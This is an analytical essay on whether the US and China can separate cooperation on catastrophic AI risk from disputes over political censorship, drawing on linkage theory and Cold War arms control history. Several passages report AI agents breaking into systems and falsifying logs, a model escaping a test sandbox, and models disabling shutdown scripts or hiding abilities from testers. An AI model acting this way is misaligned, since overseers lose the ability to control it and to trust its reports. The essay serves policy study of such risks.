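# Whether states can cooperate on catastrophic AI risk while disagreeing about political content control

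## What it means to separate catastrophic risk from political content

Governments regulate artificial intelligence for two different reasons. The first is physical danger, because a capable model might help somebody build a weapon or act in ways its operators cannot stop. The second is political, because chatbots answer questions about history, leaders and borders, and some governments want to control the answers. China regulates models for both reasons. The United States shares the concern about physical danger, but Supreme Court rulings from 2024 suggest that the constitution protects much of what software publishes, so the US government has far less power to dictate political answers. These two countries lead the development of the strongest models, so an agreement on physical dangers would achieve little unless both joined.

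The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, announced in November 2026 a new dialogue between the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. If the dialogue went on to produce a binding rule that developers must test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it, a company in Hangzhou and a company in San Francisco would both have to run that test. The Hangzhou company would also have to check that its model keeps to the Communist Party's line, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires this of all chatbot output, as Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* explains. The San Francisco company has no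 such duty, and its government would be unlikely to sign anything that seemed to approve of one. Could the two governments require both companies to run the weapons test without addressing the political check in their agreement?

A narrow agreement on catastrophic AI risk would cover weapons uplift, loss of control and self-replication, and contain no provision on political speech. It relies on issue separation, which arms controllers call compartmentalization, in which states negotiate and keep an agreement on one subject regardless of their disputes on others. The opposite practice, linkage, makes progress on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another.

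### The three hazards

Weapons uplift is help from an AI model that makes a person materially more able to build a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* retells an account by David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, of a chatbot explaining in detail how to make a pathogen resistant to drugs and how to use it against public transport. The same article cites a caution from RAND, an American research organization, that turning such advice into a working weapon still takes specialized skill and laboratory work. Uplift therefore comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't specify how much help counts as "materially" more. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a policy on the risks of advanced models, uses the test of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious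 actors, which doesn't specify an amount either. Two governments could agree on the hazard and still disagree about how much help is too much.

AI models, like pathogens, can cross borders. Someone in a third country can query an American or Chinese chatbot, or download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The 2025 edition warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to China Daily's summary, the concern is that developers train models on very broad datasets, which may contain the basics of such weapons. Drafters of an agreement would have to sort out two points. The Chinese list includes missiles but does not name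 radiological weapons, and the framework applies "loss of control" to knowledge that leaks out, while most English-speaking specialists would take the phrase to mean an AI system that escapes human control.

Loss of control of an AI system means that the system acts outside its authorized scope in ways its operators cannot promptly stop or reverse. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases, and the second shows that loss of control can cross borders, since an American company's system got into an Australian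 government's data. Chinese models can also act outside their limits. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Specialists have not settled where loss of control begins. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, reviewed the existing definitions and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The definition given above covers an agent that runs for a week before anybody notices, but not one that an engineer shuts down within a minute. A treaty would need to draw a line somewhere between these two cases.

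Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval. For example, a hypothetical agent with a task to finish and access to a cloud account could rent a server abroad, copy its files there and carry on working after its owner deleted the original. The *Safety Security Framework* reasonably treats self-replication as one of several sources of loss of control, but it should be listed separately because, unlike most failures, it can continue after the operator shuts the original system down, and the new server may be in a country where the operator's government has no authority. Chinese regulators have considered this scenario since their 2024 framework, which, The Straits Times reports, could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. A later edition, TC260's *AI Safety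 Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), cites industry reports of models that had disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers and broken out of isolation into real outside systems.

Each government therefore has an interest in how careful the other's companies are, but it may still be reluctant to help them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that if American advice made Chinese systems more controllable, China might use them in more military roles, which could raise the total risk. American officials similarly once withheld nuclear weapons control technology from Pakistan because they feared that, with it, Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. This objection would stand even if both countries had identical speech laws.

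### Political content control

Political content control means state rules on which political statements people may publish or AI models may produce, and the monitoring that enforces those rules. Chinese regulators use the broader term "content security" for keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of online services and model outputs.

The definition has two parts, which cover different kinds of harm. The first is a limit on what the model may say. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a researcher asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen named some, and added government-sponsored ones "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about democratization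 in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened.

The second part is monitoring what users ask. It is separate from refusal, because a model can refuse a question without keeping a record of it, and a company can answer every question and store each one next to the user's name. Refusal leaves the user without an answer, while a stored question can lead the police to the person who typed it.

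The distinction between limiting what a model says and monitoring what users ask matters because protection against weapons uplift uses both. A model that refuses to explain how to enhance a virus is limited in what it may say, and few people in either country would object. But refusals alone do not stop a determined user. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that some researchers had tried to evade its safeguards or obscure the purpose of risky experiments. To catch them, a developer has to monitor what users ask over time. A narrow agreement could therefore leave political speech out of every clause and still give developers a reason to build monitoring.

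### Three degrees of separation

Separation can happen in the negotiating room, in the legal texts, or inside the company that has to carry them out.

The easiest way to separate catastrophic risk from political content is to hold separate talks, where diplomats discuss AI incidents and nobody raises censorship or makes the meeting depend on it. Other subjects can still derail these talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to American export controls, according to four participants. Talks that stay on AI incidents soon involve rules for companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before an incident channel could work, both governments would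 need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other.

The second degree of separation is to put the two subjects in separate legal texts. The treaty either has no article on speech or has a carve-out, a clause that leaves speech to each state's own law. At home, the duty to test for weapons uplift is in a different law from the duty to follow the party line. China has partly done this. Framework 3.0 is the Chinese text that deals most directly with catastrophic risk, and it names deception of testers and escape from test environments. But it is only guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao pointed out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and they also cover political content.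 Beijing could separate the two fully by writing a new law, if it wanted to.

The third degree, separate technical duties, is the hardest because the same tools can serve both purposes. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices that developers use to keep models from helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, restricting access, and testing it before release. Chinese developers already do at least two of these for political reasons. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in November 2025. According to the China Media Project, it calls for filtered training data and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which developers must update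 every month. A filter that removes papers on pathogen engineering can also remove essays on Taiwanese democracy if someone adds them to its list.

A company can use the same equipment for weapons rules and political rules and still keep the two separate. A fair test is whether it could drop all its political duties tomorrow and still comply fully with the weapons rule, and whether it could prove its compliance to a foreigner without handing over political material. A developer with one question bank, one filter and one log for everything would probably fail the second half of that test. If the treaty provides for verification, so that one party can check that another is keeping the agreement, American inspectors who ask for test results would receive scores that combine refusals about anthrax with refusals about Xinjiang. If they ask how the company catches dangerous users, they would see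 a system that also catches dissidents. This would happen even though the diplomats had done everything right by holding separate talks and signing a text that doesn't mention speech, because the company would still handle both subjects in one compliance system.

### Two answers

Those who think shared danger is enough for agreement point to how similar governments' official lists of AI risks have become. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's (GCSP) *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds four concerns recurring across rival governments: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical uplift, mass persuasion, and systems that escape their operators. It also finds that South Korean and Chinese rules single out models trained with about the same amount of computation, roughly 10²⁶ operations, and that demand for testing before release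 is spreading. On this account, governments can cooperate without a common ideology, since civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, adds that countries need not harmonize their laws to share research on how models behave and how to stress-test them. However, much of this convergence is non-binding, including the voluntary American testing scheme that GCSP cites and Framework 3.0.

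The opposing view is that the parties mean different things by "safety", so an agreement would be empty or would help censors. CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* notes that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". The China Media Project found that the standard lists 31 risks under that word, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standard. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses the word even more broadly, counting foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Beijing could then report that every model had passed its safety tests and mean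 mainly the political ones. Worse, filters and monitoring methods that foreign laboratories share for use against pathogens could make censorship easier. The evidence does not fully support this view. A few questions put to three chatbots confirm that Chinese models have political limits, which Beijing does not hide, but they do not show whether the same companies also test for weapons uplift.

The second camp's strongest example is mass persuasion, which GCSP lists among the risks that "nobody disputes". Persuasion is speech, and a regulator who enforces party positions will not draw the line between manipulation and argument where an American judge would. Project Syndicate's analysis warns Washington against trying to harmonize misinformation policy with Beijing. A narrow agreement follows that advice and leaves persuasion out, but it then does nothing about a danger that GCSP ranks beside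 engineered pathogens.

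## Why states link issues, and when separation works better

Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. Japan was reluctant, but it wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had held since the Second World War. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger linked the two issues and got the limits. Imports from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea threatened the same American industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over those governments, but he resisted every attempt to bring security into the trade talks with them. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, compares these cases and concludes that a president's freedom of action may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. That could also apply to a president who wants a narrow agreement on AI while members of Congress want it to cover censorship.

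Economists and political scientists worked out much of the theory of linkage between 1979 and 1986, with trade, money, arms and the oceans in mind. They found that adding a subject to a negotiation can make an agreement possible or prevent one, and they described fairly precisely when each happens.

### How linkage can produce an agreement

Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) distinguishes linkage through coercion or threats from mutual linkage, which leaves both sides better off. Governments can link issues at several points. Vaaßen, in a paper on the University of Nottingham's website, separates negotiation linkage, in which governments bargain over two issues at once, from enforcement linkage, in which a violation on one issue also brings sanctions on the other. A third type, participation linkage, penalizes a government for staying out of an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive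 Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does this by banning members from trading ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, gave two reasons why governments link issues. Most well-publicized proposals of their time seemed to come from countries that were strong on one issue and hoped to carry that strength over to others. But linkage can also work like trade, where each side gives up something it values less for something it values more. Suppose that inspections of data centers would make the United States better off by 5 and China worse off by 2, while looser export controls on chips would do the reverse. Each country would refuse the measure that hurts it if that measure were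 offered alone, but each would gain 3 by accepting both. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls this an offsetting distributional pattern.

Musgrave's model has a similar result for policies that can move by degrees. In an example with two subjects, each on a scale from 0 to 1, Congress wants 1 on both, a foreign government wants 0 on both, and the president wants 0.5 on both. Current policy is at 0.75 on the first subject, so Congress vetoes any move down, and at 0.25 on the second, so the foreign government vetoes any move up. Separate talks therefore fail. But if the president proposes 0.5 on both subjects together, Congress and the foreign government accept, because the package is closer overall to what each wants (the distance across both scales falls from about 0.79 to 0.71).

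Both examples work only for subjects on which each side would accept a loss in return for a large enough gain elsewhere, and political content control probably isn't one of them. The Communist Party treats control of political speech as a condition of staying in power, and American courts would probably strike down a promise to restrict what chatbots publish about Chinese leaders. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses the term Deadlock for cases in which at least one side prefers no cooperation to cooperation, so that no mutual gain exists. He passes on the advice that people who study conflicts between states should suspect Deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a common interest.

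Negotiators who add a deadlocked subject to a workable package can lose the whole package. Suppose a clause on censorship would make China 10 worse off in the example above. The whole deal would then leave China 7 worse off, so China would refuse all of it, including the inspections it had been willing to accept. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, explains that adding or subtracting an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, destroy one, or let one side gain through the use of power. Sebenius also warns of unintended complexity, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that he and earlier economists expected linkage to raise the cost of negotiating.

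### Whether the subjects are really connected

These models treat issues as separate until someone links them. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) focused more on how governments come to see two issues as one. He distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator joins unrelated issues to gain bargaining power, from substantive linkage, in which the parties have come to believe that the issues are causally connected and that they cannot handle one properly without the other. Haas argued that what counts as a single issue depends on what people know and want, so it changes as their knowledge changes.

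Haas thought the Law of the Sea negotiations, which began in 1973, had packaged their issues too early. He wrote that weaker states had pressed for the package as a bargaining strategy, and that its issues had little in common except that they involved the sea. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, calls this judgment "really wrong". The outcome partly supports both views. The states finished a single convention in 1982, covering navigation, fishing and mining, which suggests that the package was workable. However, the United States refused to sign it, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining, although it liked most of the rules on navigation. The United States might have joined a separate treaty on navigation, but the poorer states would then have had less to bargain with over mining.

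In AI, it would be tactical linkage if Washington refused to discuss pathogens until Beijing released imprisoned writers. Either government could drop that demand without affecting the tests for weapons uplift. But in Chinese companies, safety and censorship share question banks, filters and user logs, so a change to the safety system may also change the censorship system. If American officials came to believe that they couldn't strengthen one without strengthening the other, the linkage would be substantive in Haas's sense, and leaving speech out of the agreement would not remove it.

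### How linkage can break an agreement

Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, and McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied what happens after governments have signed an agreement. In their models, the parties meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. McGinnis proved that linking several such games can sustain cooperation in some where it would fail if they were played separately. He also found that this cooperation is "often very brittle", because it may break down when someone tries to add or remove an issue.

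Barrett and Dannenberg tested a related kind of linkage in the laboratory. Volunteers played a game in which they could make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good, such as a stable climate, that benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. In one version, a single player's vote for linkage forced the whole group into the linked game. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it that the rest would do better by joining. Groups tried linkage less often in the second version, but they were more likely to succeed when they did. They also did better overall, especially when the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good.

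The experiment is relevant to the question of who decides to link issues, though it did not involve repression and its participants were volunteers playing for small sums, not governments. If Washington and Beijing agreed to tie their AI commitments to a trade deal, their position would resemble the second version. A condition that one legislature imposed alone would be closer to the first.

Evidence from real diplomacy on how well linkage works is limited. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, complained that the usual claims that linkage helps states reach agreements and keep them rested on suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests. Musgrave's review of earlier research found mixed results. One scholar found little evidence that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade, while another found that linkage within global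 trade organizations had sped up the opening of farm markets. Both studies concern economic bargains, so they are weak evidence about whether a link to AI safety would change how a government treats speech.

### A repeated game

A calculation shows how linkage can save one agreement and ruin another. Two governments have an agreement that each can keep or break in every round, such as a year. Keeping it is worth b per round to each government. A government that cheats gains g once, for instance because its companies skip a safety test and release their models first. The other government then ends the agreement for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger, and the cheater loses b in every later round.

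Governments care less about later rounds than about the present one. If δ (delta) is the weight they put on the next round compared with this one, then the lost benefits add up to bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on, which comes to b·δ/(1−δ). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ b·δ/(1−δ).

McGillivray and Smith (2000) describe the same condition, that the long-term benefits of cooperation have to outweigh the short-term gains from exploiting a partner. If δ is 0.7, the factor δ/(1−δ) is 2.33, so future cooperation is worth 2.33 times what it brings in each round. The table applies this factor to two imaginary agreements on AI risk, a weak one that brings each side 2 per round and a strong one that brings 4.

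| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Benefit per round | Value of future cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak risk agreement, alone | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | Fails |
| Weak risk agreement joined to trade | 8 | 5 | 11.67 | Holds |
| Strong risk agreement, alone | 6 | 4 | 9.33 | Holds |
| Strong risk agreement joined to a content dispute | 11 | 4.5 | 10.5 | Fails |
| Strong risk agreement, alone, with a 20% chance per round that an outside quarrel ends it | 6 | 4 | 5.09 | Fails |

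Linking the weak risk agreement to the trade deal sustains it because the trade deal gives governments more reason to comply than it needs. A government gains only 2 by cheating on trade, while future trade cooperation, at 3 per round, is worth 7, which leaves a surplus of 5. The weak risk agreement is short by 1.33. When the governments treat a violation of either agreement as a violation of both, the surplus covers the shortfall. Lohmann describes a similar spillover between domestic and international bargains, where credibility left over at one level supports promises at the other.

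Adding the content dispute has the opposite effect. If the two governments also promise to stop each other's political propaganda from reaching their chatbots, each can gain 5 by breaking that promise but only 0.5 per round by keeping it. Breaking only this promise would still leave a government worse off, because it would gain 5 and lose cooperation worth 10.5. But since any violation ends all cooperation, a government that breaks one promise has no reason to keep the other. Breaking both gains it 11, more than the 10.5 it loses, so the governments lose a risk agreement that would have held by itself.

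Governments that could choose freely would drop the propaganda promise. The damage comes when somebody, perhaps a legislature, requires an agreement to cover both subjects or neither. Conconi and Perroni (2000) call such a requirement "negotiation tie-in" in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*.

The last row of the table shows how separation can fail. The text of the risk agreement links it to no other issue, but in every round there is a 20% chance that some other dispute, such as one over Taiwan, will end it. The weight on the next round falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the factor falls to 1.27. A government then has a reason to cheat even while relations are calm, because it expects to lose the benefits soon anyway. With these numbers, the strong agreement survives only if the chance of a rupture stays below about 14% per round. For separation to work,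 both governments therefore have to expect it to last through a crisis.

Nobody has measured g or b for an AI agreement, and the game simplifies by assuming that two governments have identical payoffs, that each acts as a single decision-maker, and that gains from different subjects add up. It also assumes that cheating is caught at once, which matters a great deal for AI because a skipped test can stay hidden for a long time. If cheating on the strong agreement went unnoticed for two rounds, the cheater would gain 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 and lose future cooperation worth only 6.53, so the agreement would fail even without a content dispute. Better verification could do more for such an agreement than a link to trade.

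The formula also fits catastrophic risk poorly. A grim trigger punishes a cheater by ending safety cooperation, which also endangers the punisher, so the threat may not be believable. If the cheating led to an engineered pandemic, the punishment would come too late to matter. But a government whose companies skip weapons tests puts its own population at risk, which lowers the gain from cheating. Some safety measures may therefore be closer to what Oye calls Harmony, where each side would adopt them out of self-interest, without a treaty. Musgrave makes a different objection, that in games of this kind both sides are worse off without cooperation, whereas a failed negotiation often leaves things as they were.

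### The arguments for linkage

The best-known argument for linking issues is that it gives a state leverage. If Beijing wants an agreement on AI risk, Washington could refuse to sign until China relaxes its rules on how AI systems answer political questions or frees people it has jailed for their writing. On this view, signing without asking for concessions on speech wastes a rare chance to win them.

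Refusing a risk agreement would hurt Washington too. Stein compared one form of linkage to blackmail, in which success depends on whether the victim believes the threat. A threat to leave both countries exposed to engineered pathogens is hard to believe, and Beijing could wait for Washington to change its mind. Nixon succeeded with Japan because he held something that Tokyo badly wanted and the United States could do without. In the Jackson–Vanik amendment, Congress used trade rather than arms treaties to press the Soviet Union on emigration. Washington could likewise press China on speech through trade or visas and leave the risk agreement alone. A narrow agreement is a poor source of leverage, and using it that way would also invite Beijing to add demands of its own, beginning with chip exports.

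Another argument is moral. When a democracy signs an AI safety agreement with a government that censors its citizens, it treats that government as a responsible partner, and state media can show the ceremony as proof. The agreement might also lend respectability to China's use of "safety" to mean political obedience.

Defenders of separation can answer that states often make treaties with governments they condemn, and that signing one on pathogens does not endorse anything else those governments do. Chinese dissidents can catch an engineered disease as easily as the officials who censor them, so refusing to sign would leave the dissidents less safe and no freer. This argument seems right in substance as a defense of signing.

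The case for keeping the issues separate is weaker when an agreement could later help a government repress speech. If Chinese police used shared monitoring methods to find journalists, the treaty's silence about speech would not protect those journalists. The moral objection is most serious when an agreement requires states to share tools or begin new monitoring.

The claim about honesty is harder to dismiss. An incident channel works only if a government admits that something has gone wrong, and a government that punishes critics may habitually hide bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the illness later named Covid-19. An engineer in Hangzhou who discovered that a model had copied itself to outside servers might keep quiet for fear of the same treatment. Beijing could then fail to warn Washington, even if it intended to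 report such incidents, because it would not know about this one.

Lohmann formalizes this concern. A government that breaks a promise at home can trigger a breakdown of cooperation abroad, and the risk of losing cooperation in both places can make its domestic and international promises more believable. But Lohmann also finds conditions under which governments do better by keeping domestic and international issues separate.

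The honesty argument matters more for some duties than for others. If foreign inspectors can rerun a weapons test, they don't need to trust the government's account of the result. But a warning may be the only way outsiders learn of an accident inside a private laboratory. Governments also have a stronger motive to tell the truth about a system that threatens them than about a protest, and companies in democracies hide embarrassing incidents too. A clause protecting employees who report AI incidents, with no mention of political critics, would be a partial remedy. Even that would require Beijing to tolerate some unwelcome speech, so the two subjects would not be completely separate.

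### The arguments for separation

The practical case for separating issues is older than the theory of linking them. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor whom Sebenius cites, argued in a 1964 essay, *Fractionating Conflict*, that governments can choose how large to make a dispute, and that they often do better to break it into small pieces and settle the ones they can. Philosophers and lawyers have since asked whether people who disagree about fundamental values can make lasting agreements.

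Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some want to protect endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, while others think the species may be useful to people, and both groups can vote for the same law. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who can settle a case on modest grounds and leave their deepest disagreements unresolved. The side that loses the case then does not have to give up its whole view of the world.

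A rule that developers must test for weapons uplift fits this description well. An American official might support it to protect individual lives and a Chinese official to protect social stability, and neither has to persuade the other. Cases that the drafters didn't foresee are harder. Suppose a model gives no help with pathogens but writes effective appeals for people to join a violent movement. One side might count this as help to terrorists and the other as political speech, and the text couldn't settle the matter if the drafters had avoided stating a purpose. Judges have the authority to resolve such questions, but two governments have no court above them, so they would need to define the covered hazards narrowly and agree on a procedure for changing the list.

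Supporters of separation sometimes also appeal to the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. This is far more than an AI agreement needs. Rawls had citizens of a constitutional democracy in mind, and the principles they share include freedom of speech, which is what Beijing and Washington disagree about.

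Rawls contrasted this consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that the parties keep only while it suits their interests. His example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. A narrow agreement would almost certainly begin that way. The inequality in the repeated game describes such an arrangement, since the agreement lasts only as long as the inequality holds. Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into something firmer, as religious toleration did in Europe after generations of war. That is a reason for hope, but AI developers release new models every few months, and an agreement on them would have to work long before the parties became that committed to it.

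*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu and colleagues, is the most direct defense of cooperation on AI without agreed principles. They argued that misunderstanding accounts for more of the distrust between East Asia and the West than people usually suppose. They also argued that real differences need not prevent cooperation, because countries don't have to agree on standards for every area of AI and can sometimes agree on practical questions while disagreeing about abstract values. Their recommendations include translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

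Better translation would help with the double meaning of *anquan*, but it won't remove the dispute over political content control, because each government understands the other's position well and rejects it. Some practical questions also involve abstract values. The two governments' views of political freedom differ most on whether a developer should store a user's questions, for how long, and who may read them. Negotiators could agree to test models for pathogen knowledge without settling these questions, but they would find it much harder to agree on a system for catching dangerous users.

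## Human rights and nuclear arms reduction, 1969–1997

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than twenty years while disagreeing about whether people should be free to criticize their government or leave their country. This is probably the closest precedent for a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing. American policy on linkage changed several times during that period, which makes it possible to compare results.

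### Linkage under Nixon and Kissinger

Nixon set out his approach to the Soviet Union on February 4, 1969, two weeks after taking office, in identical letters to his secretaries of state and defense, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He wrote that the great issues between the two powers were connected, and that Soviet leaders couldn't expect to benefit from cooperation in one area while exploiting tension in another. The previous administration had tried to protect agreements from quarrels elsewhere. Nixon thought this approach might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but not for strategic weapons. He feared that Moscow would use arms talks as "a safety valve on intransigence elsewhere", and he wanted to keep the option of holding no talks.

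Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. In the 1950s, he said, people had assumed that a political settlement must come before an arms settlement. A school of arms controllers, to which he had belonged, then treated the arms race as a problem that governments could solve separately. But Kissinger could easily think of many incidents in the previous twenty years in which political disputes had raised the danger of war, and struggled to think of one in which the balance of arms had. A missile treaty that ignored those disputes might only make them safer to pursue.

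That argument rests on the assumption that the danger grows out of political conflict, which is reasonable for nuclear war. The assumption applies less well to loss of control of an AI system, which could happen even when two governments are on good terms.

Nixon soon softened the doctrine. On February 19 he told congressional leaders that he wanted progress on weapons and politics at the same time, but that one was not "a condition" of the other. Later that month he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, much the same, but added that he opposed an arms agreement without political progress because it would create "a sort of euphoria of peace". The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the vagueness left him free to decide case by case. The political issues he had in mind were Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin, not the Soviet government's treatment of its own citizens.

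Moscow used the same tactic when Nixon began to want a summit in 1970. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, stalled and raised the Middle East, Southeast Asia and a conference on European security. Kissinger later wrote that the Soviets "were playing our game of 1969", according to *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a secret State Department study that the CIA has since released in part.

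### Haiphong and SALT I

The doctrine's hardest test came in the spring of 1972. The two governments had agreed to hold a summit in Moscow in late May and sign the results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) there. In March, North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South with Soviet weapons. *Summit in the Balance*, a collection of American records from these weeks, includes an April 30 memorandum in which Nixon told Kissinger that he would cancel the summit unless the situation improved substantially by May 15 or Moscow promised to help end the war.

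Kissinger expected heavier bombing to make the Soviets cancel the Moscow summit, and he suggested canceling first to avoid the humiliation. John Connally, the Treasury Secretary, talked Nixon and Kissinger out of it by arguing that the United States would take the blame. On May 8, 1972, Nixon announced that American forces would resume bombing Hanoi and Haiphong and mine Haiphong harbor. Eighteen days later he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT I. It consisted of a treaty that limited each side to two sites for defense against ballistic missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

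Accounts differ on how close Moscow came to canceling. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare the summit and later defected, wrote that the leadership never seriously considered it. The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), a memorandum dated the day of the signing, describes "considerable indecision and debate" behind a show of normality. One member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, postponed a trip to Norway, and Soviet diplomats in Bonn sent confused signals about a pending treaty with West Germany. Brezhnev then had the party's Central Committee endorse his policy and demoted Petro Shelest, his most outspoken critic. The CIA's analysts inferred much of this from travel schedules and newspapers, while Shevchenko was closer to events but wrote with hindsight. At their first meeting, Brezhnev told Nixon that going ahead had not been easy. Soviet leaders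 repeated the complaint all week, but the State Department study found no sign that it interfered with the talks.

Brezhnev had good reasons to tolerate the insult. Nixon had visited Beijing in February, and Moscow feared being left out. Soviet commanders hoped that a treaty would slow the race in expensive weapons while they caught up in technology. On May 17, West Germany's parliament approved treaties that Brezhnev badly wanted, and Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the vote had undoubtedly helped Brezhnev. Nixon wanted a success before the November election.

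SALT I survived because both leaders valued it more than making a point about Vietnam. Neither had promised to keep the two subjects separate. Brezhnev did more than Nixon to separate them, since Nixon had been prepared to lose the summit.

### Trade and emigration

Congress made Soviet domestic policy an issue in US-Soviet relations. In August 1972 Soviet emigration offices began requiring people with degrees to pay between 4,500 and 12,000 rubles to leave the country, when a young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* describes the anger that followed among Jews who had applied to leave. Senator Henry Jackson proposed denying the Soviet Union ordinary tariff rates, known as most-favored-nation status, as long as it restricted emigration. Charles Vanik sponsored the measure in the House.

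The threat seems to have worked against the tax. Jackson formally introduced his amendment on March 16, 1973, in the name of 77 senators, and the Politburo discussed it four days later. According to the minutes, Brezhnev complained that the issue was endangering his planned visit to Washington and that officials had ignored his instructions about the tax. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, took the blame for a delay of several days. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* reports that some members thought repeal would look like giving in to the Americans. The government therefore kept the law but stopped enforcing it.

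Moscow confirmed this to Nixon in two private messages. Kissinger read them to American Jewish leaders on April 19, and the Office of the Historian's *99. Editorial Note* transcribes the recording. Kissinger called the Soviet wording a "face-saving formula" and said that the pending trade bill had already had its effect on the tax. Nixon warned that a law forcing Moscow to back down "before the whole world" would endanger his coming meetings with Brezhnev.

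Jackson wanted a law anyway. In October 1974 he and Kissinger exchanged letters on what Moscow would allow, and Jackson announced a benchmark of 60,000 emigrants a year. Kissinger later denied that the Soviets had committed to any number, according to JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep JM V Legislation Intact*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had already told Kissinger in a letter on October 26 that his government had given no assurances. Moscow published the letter on December 18, as JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reported. President Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law in January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet government refused to bring its 1972 trade agreement with the United States into force.

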